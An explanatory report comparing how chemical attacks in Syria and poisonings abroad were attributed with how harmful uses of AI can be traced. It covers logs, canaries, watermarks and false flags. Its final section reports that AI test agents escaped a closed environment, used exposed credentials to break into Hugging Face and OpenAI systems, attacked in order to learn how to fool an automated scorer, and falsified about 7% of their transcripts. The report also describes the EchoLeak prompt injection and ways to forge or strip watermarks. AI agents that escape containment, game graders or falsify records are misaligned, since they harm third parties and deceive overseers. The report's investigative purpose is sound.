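| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
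| April 2021 | Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The Marea attack happened eleven days after the one that the JIM had attributed to Islamic State. After the Douma report, Western governments counted nine attacks that the JIM and IIT had between them attributed to the Syrian government, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Western Countries Pledge to 'Hold Accountable' Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria*. The Kafr Zeita attack brings the total to ten.

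These investigations are slow. At Kafr Zeita, the FFM took more than five years to report that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon. The IIT opened its investigation two years after that and published its findings in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack. It has yet to report on several incidents from the list it drew up in 2019. The team chooses cases partly by severity and partly by how much reliable information already exists, so its seven findings are not a representative sample of chemical attacks in Syria.

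### Investigating from outside Syria

The Convention requires member states to cooperate with the OPCW, but the IIT cannot enforce this. Until December 2024, Syria's government did not let the team into the country or answer its requests for information. The JIM, backed by a Security Council order, had at least been able to visit an airbase and question Syrian officials. Their answers were not necessarily truthful, but investigators could compare them with other evidence.

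The IIT worked mainly with evidence that had already left Syria or that it could gather elsewhere. It interviewed witnesses, bought or requested satellite images, authenticated videos, and asked governments for information. The FFM had also taken some physical evidence out of the country, including the Kafr Zeita cylinder, which the OPCW had kept on its premises since April 2017. The IIT could therefore measure the cylinder and order new tests. Without it, the case would have depended much more on witnesses' memories of events years earlier.

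An investigation can easily become one-sided when one party boycotts it. The IIT tried to avoid this by collecting Syria's public statements and testing them as hypotheses. At Kafr Zeita, these included claims that opponents had staged the attack and that using chlorine in an open valley would have been militarily futile. The team found no concrete information to support Syria's position. Testing public statements is a reasonable way to treat a suspect that won't cooperate, but it can't fully replace the suspect's own records, which might contain an innocent explanation or reveal who gave the order.

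### After the government fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later a member of the IIT entered the country for the first time, as part of a delegation that met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who promised unfettered access. IIT staff returned in June 2025 and again in September, when Syrian officials gave them documents about Kafr Zeita. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with an IIT investigation.

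The team still had not reached Kafr Zeita itself when it finished its report, because of security and logistical problems. Its experts thought a visit would probably have added little so long after the attack, with the sites badly damaged. This is plausible, but it also shows how much the years of exclusion had reduced the value of a visit. Permission to visit a site is most useful soon after an attack, while documents and insiders can remain useful for much longer.

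The OPCW has since received far more material than it had during the war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) gives a picture of the work up to May 2026:

- Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January and three more boxes, with over 7,500 pages, in March.
- Staff left the country on 17 March because of security threats. After they returned, a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands more pages.
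- Besides the 26 sites that Syria had declared, over 100 more may have been involved in chemical weapons work. OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations.
- Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army had opened an investigation.

Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents by October, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, argues that some of the bombs found are of types compatible with those used in documented attacks, which strengthens the link between the state programme and those attacks. The OPCW had also interviewed former chemical weapons experts, who supported its earlier conclusion that the old government had never declared its whole programme.

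This material could help most in establishing who gave the orders, the question the IIT has found hardest. Satellite images and bomb fragments rarely identify a commander, but a flight order or a daily report might. The fifth report already says that the Kafr Zeita helicopter operated under the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, although the public version blacks out the name of the colonel who commanded it.

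Investigators also need to be careful with these archives. Al-Sharaa once led the Nusrah Front, which controlled Khan Shaykhun at the time of the sarin attack, and his government has a clear interest in showing that Assad's forces were guilty. Officials chose which boxes to hand over, and many people may have had access to the papers beforehand. None of this suggests that the documents are forged, but the OPCW should authenticate them as thoroughly as it would evidence from any other party to the war. It also has to preserve evidence while helping to destroy dangerous weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026.

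### The Douma dispute

The OPCW's most damaging internal dispute was over the attack on Douma, near Damascus, which killed 43 people. Investigators found one gas cylinder on the rooftop terrace of the building where most of the victims died, and another on a bed in an apartment nearby. The FFM concluded in March 2019 that a chemical attack had taken place, probably with chlorine. It could not assign blame, but its view of how the cylinders got there would point to one side. Only the Syrian government or its Russian ally could have dropped them from the air, whereas if someone had put them there by hand, rebels had probably staged the scene.

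In May 2019 someone leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had inspected the sites where the cylinders lay. He thought it more likely that people had placed both cylinders by hand. Later that year WikiLeaks published more internal documents. In one, from June 2018, another inspector complained that a rewritten draft of the FFM's interim report misrepresented the evidence, partly because laboratories had found the relevant chlorinated compounds only at very low levels. According to another, toxicologists had told the team that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

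These were serious technical objections from people who knew the case. The OPCW's inquiry, published in February 2020, examined how the material had leaked and did not try to resolve the objections. It found that both inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality, but this had no bearing on whether a cylinder fell from a helicopter. It also said that Henderson had never belonged to the FFM and had played only a minor supporting role, and that the other inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. Henderson disputed this account of his role. Arias said that the two men were not whistle-blowers and that the evidence did not support their views.

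The IIT's January 2023 report tested the hypothesis that someone had staged the attack, using outside experts, new analysis of samples and computer modelling. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. In its account, the cylinder on the terrace ruptured and quickly filled the building below with very concentrated chlorine, which helps explain why so many people died before they could get out. The report also cited credible information that Russian forces shared the airbase the helicopter flew from, so Russia was not a neutral critic of the finding.

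The IIT's account is more convincing than the staging theory because it explains the damage, the chemistry and the deaths together. But the dissenters were right that the evidence available in mid-2018 was weaker than the final case. Critics can also fairly object that the IIT was checking its own organisation's earlier work.

The OPCW would have done better to deal with the disagreement before it published the FFM's report. Staff who disagree with a finding should be able to put their reasons in the case file, and a reviewer from outside the team should have to answer them in writing. The organisation could then publish both the objection and the answer, after removing anything that might endanger a witness. It could still investigate leaks, but separately. Instead, for almost four years before the IIT published a full technical case, Russia could claim that the inspectors who disagreed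 were telling the truth and had been suppressed.

### Leaving the culprit to states

The IIT has no mandate for poisonings outside Syria. In those cases the OPCW has confirmed which poison was used and left governments to say who was responsible. A member state asks for technical assistance under Article VIII, and the OPCW sends a team to collect samples, which it keeps under its own chain of custody. Independent laboratories analyse them. The state then combines the results with evidence from its police and intelligence services.

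Britain used this method after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury on 4 March 2018. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed. The OPCW confirmed this on 12 April and found the chemical very pure, but did not say where it came from. Britain had already blamed Russia in March, and in September it charged two men whom it identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

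On 13 April, the day after the OPCW published its Salisbury findings, Dutch security officials caught Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters with equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, McLeish reports. An attribution body has to expect that the states it might embarrass will try to read its files.

Germany made a similar request in 2020, when doctors in Berlin were treating the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had fallen ill on a flight over Siberia. The OPCW confirmed in October that he had been exposed to a Novichok-type nerve agent. France and Germany then said they saw no plausible explanation other than Russian responsibility. In December, Bellingcat and other news organisations used phone and travel records to name members of a Russian security service team that had followed him. Russia denied involvement in both poisonings.

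This approach is much faster than the IIT's. The OPCW published its Salisbury findings 39 days after the attack, and it needed no vote and no permission from the suspected government. The approach also protects the OPCW from some of the political pressure of naming a state. Its weakness is that the OPCW independently identifies only the substance, not who used it. Someone who distrusts Britain's intelligence services can accept the OPCW's whole report and still doubt that Russia was responsible.

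The method also requires a capable government that wants the truth and holds the evidence. Anthony writes that the states where such poisonings took place blamed foreign powers. That is true of Salisbury, but not of the attack on Navalny, which happened in Russia. Germany had the patient and his blood samples, but Russia controlled the hotel, the airport and most of the witnesses, and did not open a criminal investigation. Paragraph 20 of the 2018 decision could not have helped Germany identify the poisoners, because it covers only states investigating an attack on their own territory. Victims in Syria were worse off, because the government that should have investigated the attacks was carrying out most of them.

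## What evidence does a harmful use of AI leave behind?

A harmful use of AI mostly leaves records, unlike a chemical attack, which leaves residue, fragments and casualties. These records belong to several organisations and disappear at different speeds. The table lists them from the victim to the developer. Its last column uses Malik and colleagues' three levels of attribution: technical (whose system acted), operational (who deployed it) and command (who authorised the deployment).

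| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces on the attacked systems | The victim | Memory until a restart; logs until someone deletes them | Technical |
| Server and traffic records | Cloud and network companies | Days to years, depending on the company and contract | Technical, sometimes operational |
| Accounts and payments | Model providers, cloud companies, banks | Often years | Operational, sometimes who paid |
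| Prompts and outputs | The model's provider | Often weeks, sometimes not at all | Operational, and what the operator intended |
| The model and its training records | The developer | Years, though the provider may change the model in use | Technical, and the developer's part |

The victim's logs show which files the intruder opened and which addresses the traffic came from, but rarely who the intruder was. The addresses usually lead to rented or hijacked servers. A cloud company can say who rented a server and where that customer logged in from. But a careful attacker will have routed the traffic through machines in several countries, so investigators have to deal with different companies and courts in each one.

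Payment records tend to last longer. International standards against money laundering call for banks to keep transaction records for at least five years. Payment records are also the most likely of these records to lead to a sponsor who never used the system. Stolen cards and second-hand accounts weaken this evidence, because the trail then ends at another victim. Chocron and colleagues think investigators can already solve individual cases by combining such records with legal orders. They worry about volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations.

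Prompts and outputs are the most revealing records, because they include the operator's instructions. But none of the records normally identifies the commander, who gives the order by phone or in a meeting. To identify the commander, investigators still need intercepted messages, leaked documents or insiders, as they do for chemical attacks.

### Three levels of access

How much an investigator can conclude depends on which of these records they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, organise AI investigations around three levels of access:

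- Full ("white-box") access covers the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, along with the training data and the records of how the developer built the model. Normally only the developer has this.
- Partial ("grey-box") access covers the system around the model: logs, prompts, the documents that the model consults and records of the agent's actions. A business that uses another company's model is usually in this position.
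- Outside-only ("black-box") access covers what went in, what came out and when. A regulator often starts here and has to ask for everything else.

In real cases, an investigator may have only part of the evidence, such as the logs without the prompts, or the weights without the training data. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a study of the agent software OpenClaw, is an example of work with partial evidence. It sorts an agent's traces into context, configuration, execution, exchanges with the model, and scheduling. It also warns that models don't always behave the same way twice, which limits how well anyone can reconstruct an incident.

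Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the three levels with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which over several weeks steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the cause. Someone may have poisoned the examples the provider used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job), planted a false entry in the assistant's document store, or hidden instructions in text that it read. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on transactions.

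| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Full | Poisoned fine-tuning examples explain the steering | High |
| Advice firm | Partial | The document store alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Outside-only | The harm is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

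The regulator has to experiment on a substitute model. It then learns that the provider has already updated the real one, so it can't test the version that caused the harm. To prevent this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record tying a piece of behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it.

The confidence grades seem too generous to the provider. Its finding depends on tracing behaviour back to particular training examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe such techniques as often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. In a real case the provider would also be a suspect, with an interest in blaming the firm's documents. An outside investigator should therefore repeat the provider's tests, not just read its report. Even then, the investigation in this example has only established which part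 of the system went wrong, and not who poisoned the training examples.

Having only outside access to an AI system can leave important questions unanswered, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows. Researchers found the flaw in 2025 and named it EchoLeak. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without its user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the public advisories don't establish why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the commands for its user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

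### What to collect first

Some of this evidence disappears within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds from most to least perishable, adapting a rule that investigators already use for ordinary computers:

1. The working memory of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The full text that the model received, including the provider's or operator's standing instructions and any documents added to it.
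3. Network traffic and the agent's commands to other software, while they are in transit.
4. The memory of the computer running the agent.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The document store, which changes as people add and remove files.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and the agent's long-term memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

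The evidence that disappears fastest usually survives only if someone was already recording it when the incident began. The model's weights and training data last for years, but the developer normally holds them. As a result, the people who first notice a harm often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it.

This order suits one investigator working through one system. When different companies hold the evidence, it makes more sense to ask all of them on the first day to preserve their records. Otherwise a provider might delete its logs while the investigator is still copying the victim's hard drives. The list also omits hosting, account and payment records because it is meant to explain why a system behaved as it did. An investigator who wants to know who used the system should add them.

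### What developers and operators need to keep

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that investigators need:

- Activity logs contain everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. They include the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers for the user and session.
- System documentation and access covers the exact version involved, how the developer trained it and what changed in each update. For serious incidents, investigators may also need to run the same version themselves.
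- Tool information covers what the agent tried to do with other software, what it got back and how it gained access.

That last detail is particularly useful for attribution, because an operator who gave the agent a stolen password is in a very different position from one whose agent found the password by itself. The written reasoning can show an agent planning to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the agent's actions.

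Providers often don't keep logs for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A victim who discovered an intrusion after two months would probably find the logs only if the provider had already noticed the misuse. Thirty days is also short for an international investigation. The Fact-Finding Mission's report on Khan Shaykhun alone took almost three months.

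The drawback of longer retention is that providers would be storing the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that was supposed to be anonymous. Ezell and colleagues suggest the reasonable compromise of keeping complete logs for a limited time by default, and for longer where an incident would be more likely or more serious, such as when agents can spend their users' money.

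AI developers have made few public commitments to trace misuse. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers, and only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered "downstream attribution". Developers may do more internally.

Even complete logs may not show which decisions a person made and which the AI system made. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, consider civilians who launch autonomous hacking systems during a war. They argue that applying the law requires knowing how much the person fixed at launch and how much the system decided afterwards, and that existing AI governance tools don't record this. An investigator with the original prompt could still work out much of it. For example, an instruction to attack a named company leaves the system much less to decide than an instruction to cause economic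 damage.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Even if the logs exist, someone has to find the right session in them. Chocron and colleagues propose using canaries, pieces of distinctive content that an investigator places where the agent will read them. The agent passes the content to its model, so the provider's logs record it alongside an account. The investigator tells the provider what to look for and when the agent read it, and the provider searches the sessions active at that time.

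The simplest canary is a random code, such as a fake reference number in a support message. When nobody filtered the agent's input, the search found every code planted in a conversation or a server response. An attacker can defeat the search with software that rewrites everything before it reaches the model, so Chocron and colleagues also tested canaries that depend on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. In the main test, the investigator secretly picks five properties from a longer list, and the provider reports any session that seems to contain at least three or four of them.

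| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

In targeted rewriting, the attacker knows the whole list of properties and alters every one they find. This can make the agent worse at its task. In separate runs on the hacking exercises, the rewriting cut the share the agent solved from 39% to 17%.

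The false-match rates are too high for a match to prove anything on its own. If 10,000 sessions were active at the relevant time, a rate of 3.6% would produce about 360 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting for conversations reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked sessions. The hacking figures are also rough, since they come from just fifteen exercises and 150 unmarked sessions. Chocron and colleagues rightly describe the result as a ranked list of candidates to review.

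An investigator can plant a canary only while the agent is still active. After an attack has ended, the investigator could search for something the agent has already read. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage works if it is unique among the sessions searched, so a strange file name or error message from the victim's server might be enough. This is probably the most useful version of the method for attribution after the fact. It requires accurate timestamps from the victim and a provider that still has its logs, and software that rewrites text would defeat it too. A match identifies only an account, which might be stolen.

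### Tracing an output to a model

Sometimes the investigator has only the output, such as a threatening message or a fake photograph. A watermark can help identify the model that produced it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good choices for the next word and picks between them at random. A watermarking system replaces the random numbers with ones calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

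European law has made these marks much more common. The European Commission published a code of practice on marking AI content on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code asks AI providers to use both watermarks and digitally signed records, and makes fingerprinting or logging optional. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all the company's recent models, and says that regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers can apply to use the watermark detector.

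A watermark shows that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point. It doesn't identify a person, organisation or conversation, and it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The signal is weak in short passages and almost absent from working code, where most symbols have to be exact. This is a serious limitation because many of the known cases are cyberattacks. Comments in code can carry a watermark, so one might have helped to identify the model that wrote exploit_agent's Russian comments, but an attacker can delete comments.

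Published error rates vary widely. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three open-source watermarking methods on 30 texts each. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of the unaltered watermarked texts. After a small AI model paraphrased the detected texts, the detectors missed the watermark in 199 of 200 attempts. One method was an open-source version of SynthID-Text, the Google technique that Anthropic has adapted. Its detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts, while the other two flagged none.

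This test was small, and its paraphrasing result is based on only 20 texts. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger test, WaterPark, which detected 99.8% of SynthID's watermarks in unaltered text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. The very high miss rate in the small test is therefore probably due to its set-up. Both tests still suggest that paraphrasing, which takes little effort and preserves the meaning, is a serious problem for investigators.

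False matches matter more than misses here, because they can lead to a wrongful accusation. *TextSeal* (2026) therefore avoids SynthID-Text's original detector, which has no guaranteed limit on its false-positive rate. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives an error rate for the company's detector.

Signed provenance records are more informative, but much easier to lose. The provider attaches a note to a file recording where it came from, and signs it cryptographically so that any later change can be detected. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the note. OpenAI therefore also puts an invisible watermark in its images, and its checking tool gives no firm result when it finds neither. For now, investigators may have to try each company's detector separately.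 Signatories of the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

Two other methods don't depend on marking the output. A statistical fingerprint identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions or from patterns in its weights. Further training, or software that rewrites the answers, can make the match less certain. An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents to the services it uses, so that someone can look up its operator. This would work well when an honest operator's agent goes wrong, but a malicious operator can leave the identifier out or steal someone else's.

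### Hosted and open-weight models

If the model was hosted, investigators can use a watermark or fingerprint to identify the likely provider and ask for its logs, which may then lead to an account, a payment and a person.

Investigators can usually trace a harmful use of an open-weight model only as far as the model, whose name reveals little about who ran it. Watermarks are also less dependable, because the operator controls the software that picks each word and can switch the watermark off. Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted models from their protocol because no outside provider has logs to search.

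Investigators can still make progress in some of these cases. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as Fireworks AI, which can keep logs even though the developer can't. The attacker may also combine an open-weight model with a hosted one, as exploit_agent's operators did, and leave records with the hosted model's provider. If police seize the attacker's computer, they may find the model file, the prompts and the agent's own logs, which could be better evidence than anything a provider has. But police normally have to identify a suspect by other means first.

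The developer's role is easier to establish than the attacker's, because the developer released the model publicly. Investigators can ask what the developer tested before release and what it knew about the model's dangerous abilities. Records of this exist whether or not anyone identifies the attacker.

### False flags

An attacker can plant evidence as well as remove it. *TimeMark* (2026) treats forging a watermark as a more serious threat than removing one, because forgery creates false evidence rather than only leaving evidence missing. Forgery is a realistic danger, since *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate in one experiment on forging a particular type of watermark.

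An attacker can also use cruder tricks, such as renting servers in another country, using a stolen account or writing comments in another language. Language models make the last much easier, because someone who speaks no Russian can now produce fluent Russian comments in seconds. Investigators should therefore give little weight to anything the attacker could have chosen freely. Provider logs and bank records deserve more weight, because the attacker would have to deceive or break into another organisation to change them. However, a genuine log of a stolen account can still lead to the wrong person.

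### How this differs from chemical evidence

A deleted log leaves investigators nothing to test, unlike a gas cylinder, which they can test years after someone dropped it, as the OPCW did with the one from Kafr Zeita.

Digital records are also much easier to alter. Changing a line in a log takes seconds and may leave no visible sign. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to deal with falsified transcripts. The usual protection is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone edits the file, recalculating the hash gives a different code. A matching hash shows that a log hasn't changed since the hash was first calculated, but not that the log was accurate then.

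*HANSARD* (2026) proposes stricter grades for records of what AI agents did. An account based on an ordinary log counts only as a source of hypotheses. A sealed log, proven intact and complete, supports a description of its contents. Claiming that an action caused the harm also requires evidence of what would have happened without that action. The lowest grade seems too harsh, because ordinary logs from two unconnected companies can be strong evidence when they agree. But the scheme rightly distinguishes an authentic record from a correct explanation.

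Suspects often hold the best evidence in both fields. Syria had the flight logs and the pilots, but investigators could study the victims, craters and munitions without its help. A developer suspected in an AI case may hold the prompts, weights and test results, and investigators may have little else to examine.

Investigators also have no reference comparable to Syria's declared stockpile, which laboratories used to match the sarin from attacks. They can compare a model file with a published open-weight model, but a match could implicate anyone who downloaded it. To compare it with a closed model, they need the developer's help.

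Digital evidence has a large advantage over residue and bomb fragments because it can record instructions. A provider's log might contain the operator's exact request, the time they made it and every step the system took afterwards.

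## How was the Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI?

OpenAI found out on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had shut them out a week earlier and had thousands of records of what they did, but it did not yet know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning, but nobody there had noticed the attack before then.

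The agents were part of an OpenAI test of the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and relied on a closed environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out, used Hugging Face credentials that were exposed online, and compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories.

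### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, three days after the company cut off the intruder's access. It describes more than 17,000 recorded events and concludes that an autonomous agent system ran the whole attack. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents, but suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong about the main model, which OpenAI had never released. An investigator who considered only publicly available models would have missed it.

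The company later published a fuller reconstruction, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Some of the best evidence came from a computing environment outside Hugging Face's own systems, which someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud company. The agents had taken it over and were using it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it and matched them with its own.

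From this, Hugging Face learned a lot about what the agents did but very little about who was running them, because the base belonged to another victim. Two clues pointed to OpenAI. The name of one of OpenAI's internal servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, and some of the agents' early requests, which Hugging Face had rejected as automated traffic, had come straight from an OpenAI server.

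It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed either clue by 16 July. The clues would have justified a private call to OpenAI's security team, but not a public accusation, because someone who had broken into OpenAI first could have left the same traces.

### Why hosted models refused to help

To analyse so many actions quickly, Hugging Face first tried hosted frontier models. The logs contained many real attack commands, which the providers' safety filters blocked because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It says that this analysis took hours rather than the usual days and did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. The model also helped decrypt most of the material the agents had encrypted.

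Open-weight models usually make attribution harder, but one made this investigation much easier. Hugging Face sensibly advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, but a small company may not have the computers to run one. Hosted providers could help by approving incident responders in advance and relaxing the filters for them in an emergency. OpenAI did this for the outside investigators who later worked on the case, after its filters had caused them problems too.

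### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. The table shows what each company knew from then on.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | No sign of an attack | Links suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff let the test continue |
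| 5 to 7 July | No sign of an attack | Finds that an intruder has had administrator access to an internal server, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11 to 13 July | Suffers the main intrusion and cuts off access | Has records of the attack but does not notice it |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack, with the model unknown | Has not connected the attack with its agents |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, a customer | Asks whether the attack affected its own data |
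| 19 July | Still does not know who did it | Investigates an alert about its research systems, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Knows who ran the agents | Discloses its role publicly |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The 17 July date, from OpenAI's later written report, is probably more reliable.

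On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents had begun attacking. The alert was lucky, because OpenAI says these actions played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

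### The match on 20 July

OpenAI's staff traced the agents' activity to an account on an outside storage service, where they found Hugging Face credentials among the files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its systems, and that it had come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

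The credentials alone would have been only moderate evidence, because the agents had found some on the open internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The storage account and the server name made coincidence very unlikely, and the agents' transcripts then confirmed the link to OpenAI.

The credentials happened to link the intrusion to OpenAI because they appeared in both companies' records. But nobody had set up a way to compare those records, and the companies made the connection only because OpenAI asked for help with a routine security task.

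### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They worked under these terms:

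- The inquiry had seven agreed questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they concealed it. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.
- OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and OpenAI supplied it.
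- They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.
- They could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

The investigators tested whether the data was complete. During the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they picked 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

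OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new test, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board between 7 and 13 July.

This is a good way to check evidence that a suspect has selected, and it changed the result. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had managed to falsify some of the transcripts. However, the test can't show whether the messages themselves were genuine. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the server that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered them in any important way but could not rule it out.

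### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so.

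The inquiry also changed the explanation for the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar motive. But the transcripts show that within hours of contacting each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

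METR's explanation is more convincing because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Hugging Face's inference was still reasonable, since it had a record of the agents' actions but not of their reasoning.

At least 96 of the examined transcripts, about 7%, were false in places about what an agent had done or what had happened as a result. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification would be hard to detect.

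OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Otherwise, METR's account is more credible because it is based on a count of specific cases in OpenAI's own data. Either way, a developer's transcripts should not count as proof of what an agent did until someone has compared them with records that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's platform logs could serve that purpose for part of this attack.

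### Using AI to investigate AI

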